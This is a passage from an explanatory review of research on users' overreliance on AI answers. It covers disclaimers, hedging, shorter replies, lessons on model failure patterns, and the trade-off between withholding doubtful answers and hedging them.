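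The disclaimer didn't clearly help with the jars. Withholding the answer, here by leaving out the last step of the calculation, made people much less likely to follow advice, whether or not it was helpful. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, they resisted unhelpful advice 43% of the time instead of 15%, but also ignored helpful advice 33% of the time instead of 9%. Their sensitivity to the difference between helpful and unhelpful advice hardly changed (0.26 compared with 0.30). They also spent much longer on the advice, and some may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing.

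None of the aids significantly improved people's final answers in either task. On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. If they had always picked the better of their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62.1%.

Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers note that this may itself make people think harder. Designs that make people stop and think are called *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people who were writing with AI and had to judge plans, some with planted errors. The designs made few reliable differences to how often people missed errors or doubted sound plans. With one design, Assumptions, the odds of an accurate judgment were less than half the odds with no aid.

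### Disclaimers in a real class

Two of the same researchers also tested disclaimers in a university database course in Canada. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students a GPT-4 tutor for a graded assignment, which 199 students completed. The students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For about half of the students, the tutor's replies included a reminder to check them.

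The GPT-4 tutor lowered students' marks by an average of 0.05 out of 1 with the disclaimer and 0.14 without it, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = .06). Overall, students still became more confident in their answers. They could tick several options, including "None of these", and tended to ask the tutor whether a particular option was correct. It often wrongly said yes.

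The researchers recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. But because the tutor's help on this question was mostly poor, a student who ignored everything it wrote would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the disclaimer made students better judges of the advice or just less willing to take it. Students with the disclaimer did write longer messages to the tutor, which might mean they were thinking harder.

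The study also covered only one assignment, and the researchers warn that the effect may wear off. People who see the same warning under every answer tend to stop noticing it. Some students didn't think checking should be their job, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

### Shorter answers and constant hedging

In a 2026 paper, Li and colleagues tested two changes to a teaching chatbot. The first made it less wordy. Learners who used the terser version were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they didn't consult other resources more often.

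These two results are consistent. Like the contradictions in Kim's experiment, a logical fallacy is visible in the answer itself, and it is probably easier to see in three sentences than in three paragraphs. A reader has to look up a date to catch an error in it, and the terser chatbot didn't make learners more likely to do so.

The second change was to make the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but rejecting a wrong answer doesn't teach the right one, and the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need something else to keep them engaged.

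Like the warning in the table at the start of this section, a hedge on every answer can change a reader's criterion but contains no information about which answers are wrong. Hedges that vary with the model's confidence contain some of that information, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the hedges matched the model's confidence.

The wording of a hedge also affects how well people catch errors. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine. When the search engine hedged in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to people following fewer of its wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues note that an impersonal phrase such as "there is an uncertainty" was less effective.

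### Teaching people where models fail

A teacher or company can tell people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, instead of marking individual answers. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with exam questions that GPT-3.5 answered, but it didn't make people more accurate when they had the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated three possible reasons for this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

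One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered to teach. The researchers sorted questions by subject or skill and calculated two figures for each group:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors.

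Another possibility was that people had learned inaccurate descriptions of the errors. The 2023 team had used software to group similar questions and describe what they had in common. When Stringham and colleagues tested this method on known failures, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for accuracy. Giving GPT-4o the questions that a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

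The researchers also thought the 2023 study had measured the wrong thing, because a person who doesn't know statistics may correctly decide not to trust the model on a statistics question and still answer it incorrectly. They repeated the study with 20 people, asking whether they would use the model for each question instead of asking for the answer. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail.

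This is promising, but the evidence is limited. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and there was no comparison group without a lesson. Predictions on questions about moral scenarios also got much worse, with accuracy falling from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions where they didn't fit. However, the 20 questions covered so many subjects that the figure for each rests on very few questions.

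With better models, there is also less to teach users about where errors occur. On the same school maths problems, only one group was worth teaching for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of the model's errors. A user who learned to recognise that group perfectly would still face the other 88.8%. If the error ratio in a group is 0.5, a user who doesn't use the model for any of that group loses two right answers for every wrong one she avoids.

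A more general lesson may stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on one model's weaknesses. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Some had attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work, why they make mistakes and how to judge their answers. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important details and so tended to produce poor answers.

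Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils, but the two groups accepted similar shares of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%). The workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also differed more between good and poor prompts than the other pupils' did. This suggests that the workshop made them better at telling good from poor and didn't just make them more doubtful.

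The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody has yet shown that the benefit lasts beyond two days.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Companies can also reduce the number of errors users have to catch. Training on hindsight ratings did this in the shopping experiment. A simpler option is for the model to withhold any answer it is unsure of, but this would also remove many correct ones, as in the earlier example from Yona and colleagues.

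For that example, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They gave the answers well-calibrated confidence scores, with right answers tending to score higher (AUC 0.71, within the range for real models). They then raised the score an answer needed before the model would give it. When wrong answers had fallen from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model was withholding 52% of its right answers.

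The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Out of every 100 questions, the model would give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and withhold its answers to the other 59. About 12% of the answers a user received would therefore still be wrong.

| AUC of the model's confidence | Right answers withheld to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
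| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

Yona and colleagues found no method that comes close to 0.95 for questions of this kind. The same limit applies to highlighting and hedging when they depend on the model's confidence. A designer can choose how many answers to mark, but unless the confidence signal improves, marking more of the wrong answers also means marking more of the right ones.

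Yona and colleagues argue that models should give doubtful answers with an honest hedge instead of withholding them. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and about 60 are right, withholding them all would lose about 60 right answers. With a hedge, users still get those answers and know to check all 100. The hedge helps only if users do the checking.

Models don't yet hedge very accurately. On a scale where 1 means that a model's wording perfectly matches its confidence and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even a model with a perfect score would still make some errors confidently. It would state these errors without a hedge, and users who had learned to rely on hedges could be especially likely to accept them, just as the doctors accepted most wrong answers that came with a citation.
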